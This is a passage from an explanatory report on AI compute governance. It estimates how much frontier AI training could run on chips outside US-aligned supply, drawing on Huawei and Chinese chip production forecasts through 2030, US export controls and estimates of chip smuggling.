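# How Much Frontier AI Training Could Run Outside US-Aligned Chip Supply

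## What does it mean for AI training to run outside US-aligned chip supply?

Developers train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by running many thousands of specialised chips for months to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that make up a model. Researchers call the computing power involved compute, and measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Almost all the chips are US-aligned supply, meaning that they come from firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, or depend on those firms' parts and machines, and that US and allied export rules can apply to them. Training happens outside this supply when a developer uses chips that none of these firms can take back or attach terms to, such as Chinese-made chips or chips smuggled into China.

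Under one proposal for AI safety, the firms that sell and rent chips, or their governments, would supply only developers who protect their models against misuse. A developer that could get enough chips elsewhere to train a leading model could ignore those terms.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes two core components. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, holds the data and feeds it to the logic die.

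The American firm Nvidia leads in AI chip design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, at over 90%. Its share is smaller when other kinds of AI chip are counted. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the computing power that the main sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google second and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, at about 3%. Nvidia's software protects its position as much as its chip designs do. Nvidia has refined its programming system, CUDA, for more than fifteen years, while developers often call Huawei's equivalent unstable and poorly documented, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

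Chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. This stage of production is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that they can withhold the product or set terms for it.

ASML's machines go to a handful of factories. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for advanced processes, and Samsung of South Korea held the rest. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older lithography machines. It can still print advanced chips with them, but Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with about 90% of TSMC's on a comparable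 process. Restricted access to newer lithography machines therefore limits Chinese output and raises its cost, but doesn't stop it.

HBM comes mainly from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and is the scarcest part in Chinese production. It has to sit right beside the logic die on another piece of silicon, called an interposer, with thousands of tiny wires connecting the memory to the die. Assembling these parts is called packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. TSMC dominates the packaging stage as well.

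Companies such as Dell and Supermicro, both American, then build the finished chips into servers. Many firms can do this work, but ownership of the data centres that house the servers is much more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of the compute they use.

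*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares the AI chip supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Many steps in the chip chain have between one and three manufacturers, whereas each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59.

### Safeguards as a condition of supply

A government can use a chokepoint to deny chips to a rival or to bargain. Under the proposal, a developer who wanted a large quantity of compute would first have to meet a supply condition by showing that it kept minimum safeguards against misuse. These could include a model that refuses to help someone make a biological weapon and enough security to prevent theft of the weights. The seller or cloud company would check the evidence, supply the chips, and cut the developer off if the safeguards lapsed.

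The scheme would have to bind every frontier developer, meaning every developer whose models are at or near the best available. If nine developers block requests for help with a pathogen and the tenth does not, an attacker can use the tenth's model. Nine-in-ten compliance would therefore do little to prevent misuse, although in most fields it would remove a good part of the harm. Small laboratories can stay outside the scheme, because a weak model is not much use to an attacker even without safeguards.

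The condition also has to take effect before training ends, because compute suppliers cannot police use that requires only a few chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, observes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If the developer publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run and alter it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip.

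"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave the idea its current form. It argues that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a regulator can count, that fill large, visible buildings, and that only one user can use at a time. The paper comes closest to describing a supply condition when it discusses cloud companies. A developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before getting access to the compute, and would lose access after a violation. The paper recommends that regulators set these terms, because cloud companies make money by granting access.

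They offered this as an option to explore, and disagreed among themselves about which of their options were desirable. They also recognized its main weakness. Cutting developers off gives them a reason to smuggle chips, use larger numbers of weaker ones, and eventually build a supply chain with no US involvement, which would eliminate the leverage.

Belfield, one of the nineteen, proposed institutions to carry out the idea. Under his domestic proposal, a company that refused oversight of its largest training runs would be unable to accumulate the chips for one. Internationally, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would bar exports of large quantities of the best chips to any state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. The key firms are in five allied countries, so only a small group of countries would need to take an active part. Those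 countries would also have a motive to refuse chips to a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers with lax rules.

Belfield gives two reasons to think the arrangement could hold. The first is that chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations arrive so fast that a buyer who loses access soon falls behind. This is persuasive for a developer who wants to stay at the frontier, but less so for one who wants a model of some fixed and dangerous level of ability, since the compute needed to reach any given level falls every year as training methods improve. The second is that smuggling was small in scale and an independent Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away". Belfield wrote that in September 2024, and much of the case for supply conditions depends on whether it is still true.

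Later proposals mostly add detail about implementation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines cloud companies as intermediaries that would verify customers' identities and track how much compute those customers use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes national licensing offices that would rule on each export based on chip type, buyer, intended use and volume, under common safety standards.

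Google is an awkward case that gets little attention in this literature. It designs its own chips with help from Broadcom, another American firm, and runs them in its own data centres. No chip seller or landlord can impose conditions on it, so any conditions would have to come from the US government or from TSMC, further up the supply chain.

### US export controls since 2022

The United States already uses these chokepoints, chiefly to keep compute from China. Its export controls depend on a buyer's country and ownership, not on a developer's safeguards, but a government-backed supply condition would probably use the same licences. US law also claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

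The current series of US chip export controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above set levels of arithmetic speed and networking speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts that the limits covered Nvidia's A100, and that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, Chinese versions of its two best chips with about the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits, ending those sales. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20, which it sold in China from early 2024 until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for it. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that it would get licences to resume sales.

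Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had widened the controls. The law firm King & Spalding lists further rules in October and December 2024. In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration ended, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The US loosened its chip export policy towards China in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Under the terms in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. This is a useful precedent because it shows that a US chip licence can already include terms about what the buyer does after delivery.

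Renting was the remaining gap, because controls on physical exports did not stop a Chinese company from using American chips in someone else's data centre. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes a bill to close this gap that had passed the House of Representatives. The administration acted first, through a rule in force since 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

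### How firm a hold suppliers keep

The hold that a US-aligned firm has on compute depends mostly on where the chips are and who has them.

| Compute | What a US-aligned supplier can still do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| US-aligned chips that a developer rents abroad | Suspend the account or cap its use | Strong |
| Chips not yet sold | Refuse the sale, or write safeguards into its terms | Strong |
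| Chips already delivered | Withhold repairs, software updates and newer chips | Little |
| Smuggled chips | Refuse service if they come to light | Almost none |
| Chinese-made chips | Withhold foreign parts and machines from the maker | None directly |

Control is strongest when chips are rented, because the cloud company keeps the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, lists denying compute to customers who break the rules as highly feasible and already in wide use. Possession also explains the rows where control is weaker. Whoever physically holds a chip controls its power and network connection, and after delivery that is the buyer.

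Engineers might change this by building the condition into the chip. Sastry and colleagues describe a digital licence that the owner would have to renew periodically, and the chip would slow or stop if the licence expired, though they call such mechanisms highly speculative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes selling chips with tamper-resistant modules of this general kind to a wider range of countries, because the constraint would then travel with the hardware. Neither idea would affect chips already installed.

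Smuggled chips are worse for the supplier, who usually does not know where they are. Barnett points out that without formal records they may also go undetected by financial and supply-chain checks. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, which may make them less reliable, although outsiders do not seem to know how well other engineers can repair them.

Chips in the Chinese-made category can contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean makers. Those suppliers lost their leverage over the chips once the parts reached Huawei. Suppliers of chipmaking machines keep theirs longer, because a factory needs parts and new equipment for years.

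Unconditioned compute is compute that no US-aligned supplier can withdraw or make dependent on safeguards. It comes from chips that have already been delivered, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips. Rented chips and future sales are excluded, even when the customer is a Chinese company. Counting all the compute that Chinese developers use therefore overstates how much is beyond suppliers' control.

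### Counting chips, and three different shares

AI chips vary so much in power that a plain count of them means little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same arithmetic speed on paper:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's)

ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at about 1.5 million chips. Each has roughly 0.15 of an H100's speed for calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, so together they equal about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

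The H20 example also shows that H100e leaves out memory speed. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models, as opposed to training them. H100e leaves out networking too, so the H800 counts as one full H100e even though Nvidia slowed its connections to other chips. In training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. Software also affects utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that does useful work in training. Epoch AI thinks the H100e figure probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips because their software is less mature. H100e totals are therefore likely to overstate how much training a pool of Chinese-made chips can do.

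Even with a perfect unit, we would still have to choose whether to measure installed stock, yearly output or frontier training. Suppose 20 million H100e are installed worldwide, of which 1 million (5%) are unconditioned. During the year, factories produce another 10 million, of which 200,000 (2%) are unconditioned. Developers carry out ten frontier training runs that year, each on 100,000 H100e. If one developer has 100,000 unconditioned H100e in a single cluster and uses them for one of those runs, the unconditioned share of frontier training is 10%. With the same stock and output, that share would be zero if the unconditioned H100e were split among fifty companies that had 20,000 each and could not pool them.

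Training runs matter most for a supply condition, because an attacker needs only one unprotected frontier model. Barnett makes the related point that a large enough number of untracked chips could support a large hidden training run even when most of the world's chips are easy to track. Percentages can mislead here, because the unconditioned share of chips can fall while the number of unconditioned chips grows. By the end of the year in the invented world, the unconditioned share has fallen from 5% to 4%, but the unconditioned stock has grown by a fifth, to 1.2 million H100e out of 30 million.

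## How many AI chips can Huawei and other Chinese makers produce through 2030?

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the same total rated computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s that year, about 25 times as much. Other Chinese makers probably add between a fifth and a third to Huawei's total.

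Further growth depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese-made HBM. An optimistic estimate for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100e. All of these chips would be unconditioned compute.

### Logic, memory and packaging

Whichever is scarcest of logic dies, HBM and packaging capacity sets the output:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

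Yield is the share of manufactured items that work. Huawei's output is limited by whichever working component runs out first. Its Ascend 910C, for example, needs two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte (GB) stacks of memory, 128 GB in total. If Huawei had enough dies for a million 910Cs but enough stacks for only 300,000, it could build at most 300,000, and buying more dies would not help.

SMIC makes the logic dies with older lithography machines, which reduce both transistor density and yield. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold density lead through 2030.

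Yield falls exponentially with the area of a die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. The same formula gives about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. This is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller, even though that made the chip slower.

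SMIC has capacity to spare, even with poor yields. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts dies. If SMIC used all this capacity for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. Much of the capacity now goes to phone processors, which are smaller and easier to make, but Beijing could change that priority. Huawei is also building its own factories.

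Memory is much scarcer. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only about 5,000 of those went to HBM. A smaller firm, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. To turn ordinary memory into HBM, a manufacturer has to thin the dies, run vertical connections through them and stack eight or more, with many chances to ruin the stack.

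CXMT was preparing in late October 2026 to start limited production of HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). But only 20% to 30% of its output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

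Packaging is less of a concern for now. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work. But later Ascend chips will need bigger packages with more dies, so each failed package will waste more working dies.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all the logic dies available to it. With only CXMT's HBM, they expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

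Prices suggest that the shortage has continued. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. Huawei raised the price of its new Ascend 950DT chip by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

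### The foreign stockpiles

Huawei avoided these limits in 2024 and 2025 by using foreign parts. It bought logic wafers from TSMC through a shell company, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimated that these wafers supplied more than 2.9 million dies, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs at two dies each. They expected Huawei to use them up by about mid-2026. SMIC could by then make enough dies to replace them, so running out was not a serious problem.

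The memory stockpile was harder to replace. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, and Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million GB of this memory left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80%. The estimate assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million GB. By the end of 2025, Huawei had built roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Those chips contain 97 million GB, and at the same yield Huawei would have used about 122 million GB to make them.

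Epoch AI thinks Huawei stretched the stockpile further by putting some smuggled HBM into its 2025 chips. That would have saved enough older memory for another 150,000 910Cs, bringing the number Huawei could build in 2026 to 430,000. This estimate is weak because Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled HBM from unusually high sales at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI itself calls the result highly speculative.

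In this model, the HBM stockpile runs out by the end of 2026. From 2027, Huawei needs Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or a chip design that doesn't use HBM.

### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production agree closely. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Ascend chips, and Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 shipments, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips that year, most of them far more powerful than Huawei's.

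Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million chips on how much memory Huawei could get. The last column of the table below converts Epoch's chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 of an H100 and each 910C as 0.77. The total is within about 1% of Epoch's published figure of 880,000 H100e.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
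| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM account for only about a seventh of the computing power, and half of the chips have no HBM. Huawei designed two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies. The 950PR uses slower memory, similar to the memory in phones and laptops, and moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT.

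The slower memory is good enough for some work. When an AI model receives a prompt, the chips first process all of it at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data they fetch. Huawei intends the 950PR for this stage. To write the answer, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has the largest known plans for the 950DT. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

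The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is the most doubtful in the table. A 950DT needs memory at least as good as HBM3, and CXMT was still preparing for limited HBM3E production in late October. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name but did not identify the manufacturer. If all 240,000 chips were delayed until 2027, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall to about 1.26 million chips, or roughly 760,000 H100e.

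Huawei will produce far less computing power than Nvidia this year, even if the estimates are off by a plausible margin. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, about four times as many as Huawei, each with roughly seven times the arithmetic speed. Even at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the company produces only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### How earlier forecasts fared

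Two forecasts from late 2025 underestimated Huawei, for different reasons.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Huawei's and Nvidia's yearly output in computing power. In its median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, which would be under 3% of Nvidia's output in 2025 and 1% by 2027. McGuire's better-known figures of 5%, 4% and 2% come from an aggressive case with twice as many chips each year. McGuire considered that case's 800,000 chips for 2025 to be double the highest public estimates, but Huawei made close to that number. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between the two cases.

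McGuire's forecast is more reliable on the trend than on production totals. Huawei can double its output and still fall further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia is also making more chips and each new generation is much faster. But McGuire extrapolated from public production estimates without checking how many chips the available memory could support. The forecast's median case for 2027 is 2 million Ascend 950s, or about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to reach that level with Chinese HBM until 2028.

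Patel and colleagues did model memory. In September 2025 they predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026 and that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips that year than in 2025. Their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to the 240,000 that Epoch AI now attributes to Chinese HBM. The other 1.2 million or so chips in Epoch's estimate use either foreign HBM, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025, or slower memory, which they dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

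The forecast of CXMT's HBM was therefore about right, but Huawei found a way to sell chips without it. This is a reason to be careful with any forecast that derives Huawei's output from HBM alone, including Epoch AI's for 2028.

### The other Chinese makers

Huawei made only about half of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese firms shipped in China in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by The Decoder. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head was second with 265,000. Baidu's Kunlunxin and the specialist designer Cambricon shipped 116,000 each, and smaller firms shipped the other 340,000 or so. Chinese firms together had 41% of a home market of about 4 million cards, while Nvidia still led with 2.2 million.

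The other makers matter much less when measured by computing power. In April 2026, ChinaTalk published a cumulative count of Chinese-made AI chips that totaled about 904,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

| Maker | Chips sold to date | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
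| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 |

Other Chinese makers had sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but their chips averaged only 0.17 H100-equivalents (H100e) each, compared with 0.56 for Huawei's. Some of the counts for smaller makers stop in mid-2025, so their true share is probably a little higher. Chinese factories could not have produced this stock alone, because many of the Huawei chips contain foreign parts.

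If Huawei still accounts for nearly four-fifths of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips, Chinese makers will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. That is more than ChinaTalk's total for all previous years.

The other makers also compete with Huawei for parts. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, and that its share falls to 65% by 2028 as Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others expand. Supply, rather than demand, holds these makers back. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) notes that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

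### Huawei's revised roadmap

In September 2026, Huawei moved up the release of its next AI chip, the Ascend 960. Under the plan it had announced a year earlier, the 960 would follow the two 950s in late 2027, and the 970 would arrive in late 2028 (Caixin Global, 2025). Huawei now intends to release a 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes the 960DT, which is coming three quarters early, as the version for training, and reports that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up.

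Huawei says each generation will double the computing power of the last. If so, the 960 would be about as fast on paper as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 970, still due in 2028, would come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. The 980 and 990 follow in 2029 and 2030.

Most of these gains have to come from putting more silicon into each package. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%. Huawei's more radical technique, LogicFolding, stacks one layer of logic on top of another, but it will not reach Ascend chips until the 990. Huawei is trying it first on phone processors, which are small and run cool.

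Releasing the 960DT early would raise Huawei's total computing power for 2027 only if the chip does more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, because an early launch doesn't increase Huawei's supply of HBM. If the 960 has twice the speed and twice the memory of the 950, a fixed supply of HBM makes half as many chips with the same total computing power. Huawei will also lose the roughly 330,000 H100e that the foreign stockpile is providing in 2026, so its output could fall in 2027.

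### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI's model starts with the number of memory wafers Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote to HBM: 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It adds a tenth for XMC, deducts losses and the share that goes to other chip designers, and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. It then divides the remaining memory among the chips on Huawei's roadmap.

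| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

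Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM rises about eightfold between 2026 and 2028. The headline figures show much less growth, from 880,000 H100e to 1 million, because the 2026 figure includes chips made with stockpiled, smuggled or ordinary memory, which the 2028 figure excludes.

Nvidia's lead over that output is nearly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into memory and speed. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to about 9 times. So as China solves its memory problem, the slower logic of Huawei's chips will become the main handicap.

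Smuggled HBM could raise the total for 2028. If Huawei smuggled as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it, its output would double to about 2 million H100e. This is easier to imagine than the case Epoch AI tests, in which Huawei smuggles ten times the domestic supply. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers the case implausible.

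Output could rise from 1 million H100e in 2028 to 12 million or more in 2030 because Chinese firms would have more memory and Huawei's chips would use it more efficiently. The optimistic case assumes that by the end of 2030 Chinese firms process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That is 600,000 wafers a month, more than five times the capacity expected at the end of 2028. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 in 2030. By its figures, the 980 does two to three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's 2028 chips. Together, the two changes raise output roughly fourteenfold.

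The 2030 forecast is also more optimistic than the 2028 one, which is a median. The 2030 forecast uses a wafer figure well above the 1.4 million a month that some analysts expect. With 1.4 million, and everything else the same, the range would be about 8 to 13 million H100e. Huawei has not published specifications for the 980, so Epoch AI extrapolated from the trend in earlier chips and calls its calculation a rough scenario.

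The 2030 case also assumes that logic and packaging keep up. If the 980 is about four times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision (about 4 H100e), Huawei would need to make 3 to 4.5 million of them. Each would be eight times as fast as a 950 but made on a process only slightly denser, so it would need much more silicon. SMIC's wafer supply could become the bottleneck again.

Huawei looks stronger when chips are compared by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2028 output, using only Chinese HBM, to equal 2.8 million H100s by this measure, or 3.2% of Nvidia's output. Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic across the industry, so a delay of three or four years sets Huawei back less. Nvidia's B300, for example, does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the Ascend 950DT but moves data only twice as fast. For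 training, though, arithmetic is usually the better measure.

Other Chinese makers would add to these totals. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, they would receive about a third of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei, China's total output of AI chips with domestic HBM that year would be about 1.5 million H100e.

### What could change the forecasts

Huawei could raise output soonest by making more chips without HBM. Epoch AI examined an earlier roadmap, which had systems based on the 960 arriving in late 2027 and gave no sign that Huawei would repeat the design of the 950PR. Huawei has since announced a 960PR. If that chip uses ordinary memory, which is uncertain, and Huawei makes 750,000 a year, it would add about 760,000 H100e, enough to nearly double the estimate for 2028. CXMT makes ordinary memory in large volumes, so output would depend more on SMIC than on memory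 supply. The chips would be less useful than the H100e total suggests, because their processors would often have to wait for data.

CXMT could also make more HBM than Wang and colleagues expect. They see little chance that CXMT will speed up its overall expansion, because new factories take years to build, but it could convert more of its existing lines to HBM. CXMT should have capacity for about 500,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, and their forecast assigns only a fifth of that to HBM. If the share were two-fifths throughout the forecast period, Huawei's output of chips that use Chinese HBM would double, to about 2% of Nvidia's output.

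A worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory more profitable than HBM, so CXMT has a financial reason to favor ordinary memory. Its operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese government may care more about AI chips than about CXMT's margins, and Wang and colleagues already assume some government pressure. Poor yields are harder to overcome. Epoch AI expects them to improve by 2028, but if CXMT's yields stay near 20% or 30%, the forecast for that year is too high.

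YMTC, which makes storage chips and has experience bonding layers of silicon, may become a second large Chinese supplier of HBM. It plans to use half of a new plant for the type of memory that goes into HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Tom's Hardware has also warned that stacking and assembly could limit Chinese HBM production even when the memory dies are good.

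Chinese-made lithography machines are unlikely to affect AI chip production much before 2030. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after that, and even with a working prototype, it would take years to make enough of them to equip factories. For now, denser logic would make each chip faster but would not ease the HBM shortage. In the 2030s, a Chinese supply chain with its own advanced machines could grow without the limit that SMIC faces today.

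Tighter controls on chipmaking machines would lower the forecasts. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese firms have got around existing controls. When the US announces a new restriction, Japan and the Netherlands often match it six months later or not at all, and Chinese firms use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. Some older ASML machines that can print advanced logic chips are still legal to sell to China.

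For HBM, the most useful machines to control are those that make the vertical connections through each memory die. The American firm Lam Research cannot freely sell its etching machines for this step to China, but Epoch AI lists those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. Patel and colleagues thought that well-designed controls could greatly slow CXMT's conversion of ordinary memory lines to HBM if they also covered the packaging firms it can send the work to. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools by the end of 2024, so new controls would probably reduce output more in 2029 and 2030 than in the next two years.

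## How many export-controlled chips are smuggled into China?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought AI chips into China with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s (660,000 H100e). This is the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. At the median, smuggled chips would provide roughly a third of the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's. For comparison, all the AI chips that Chinese makers had sold by April 2026 totaled 904,000 H100e, according to ChinaTalk's count.

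The estimate covers finished chips and servers that entered China. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and smuggled HBM that Huawei may build into its own products.

### From known cases to a total

Every smuggled chip leaves the lawful supply chain outside China and then reaches a user in China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and uses each to make a separate estimate of the total number of chips smuggled.

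Epoch AI collected allegations of diversion from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) account for 141,000 H100e, and chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, account for 111,000. Ten smaller cases make up the rest.

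Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Other smuggling never comes to light. A simple version of the calculation allows for both:

total smuggled = alleged H100e × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

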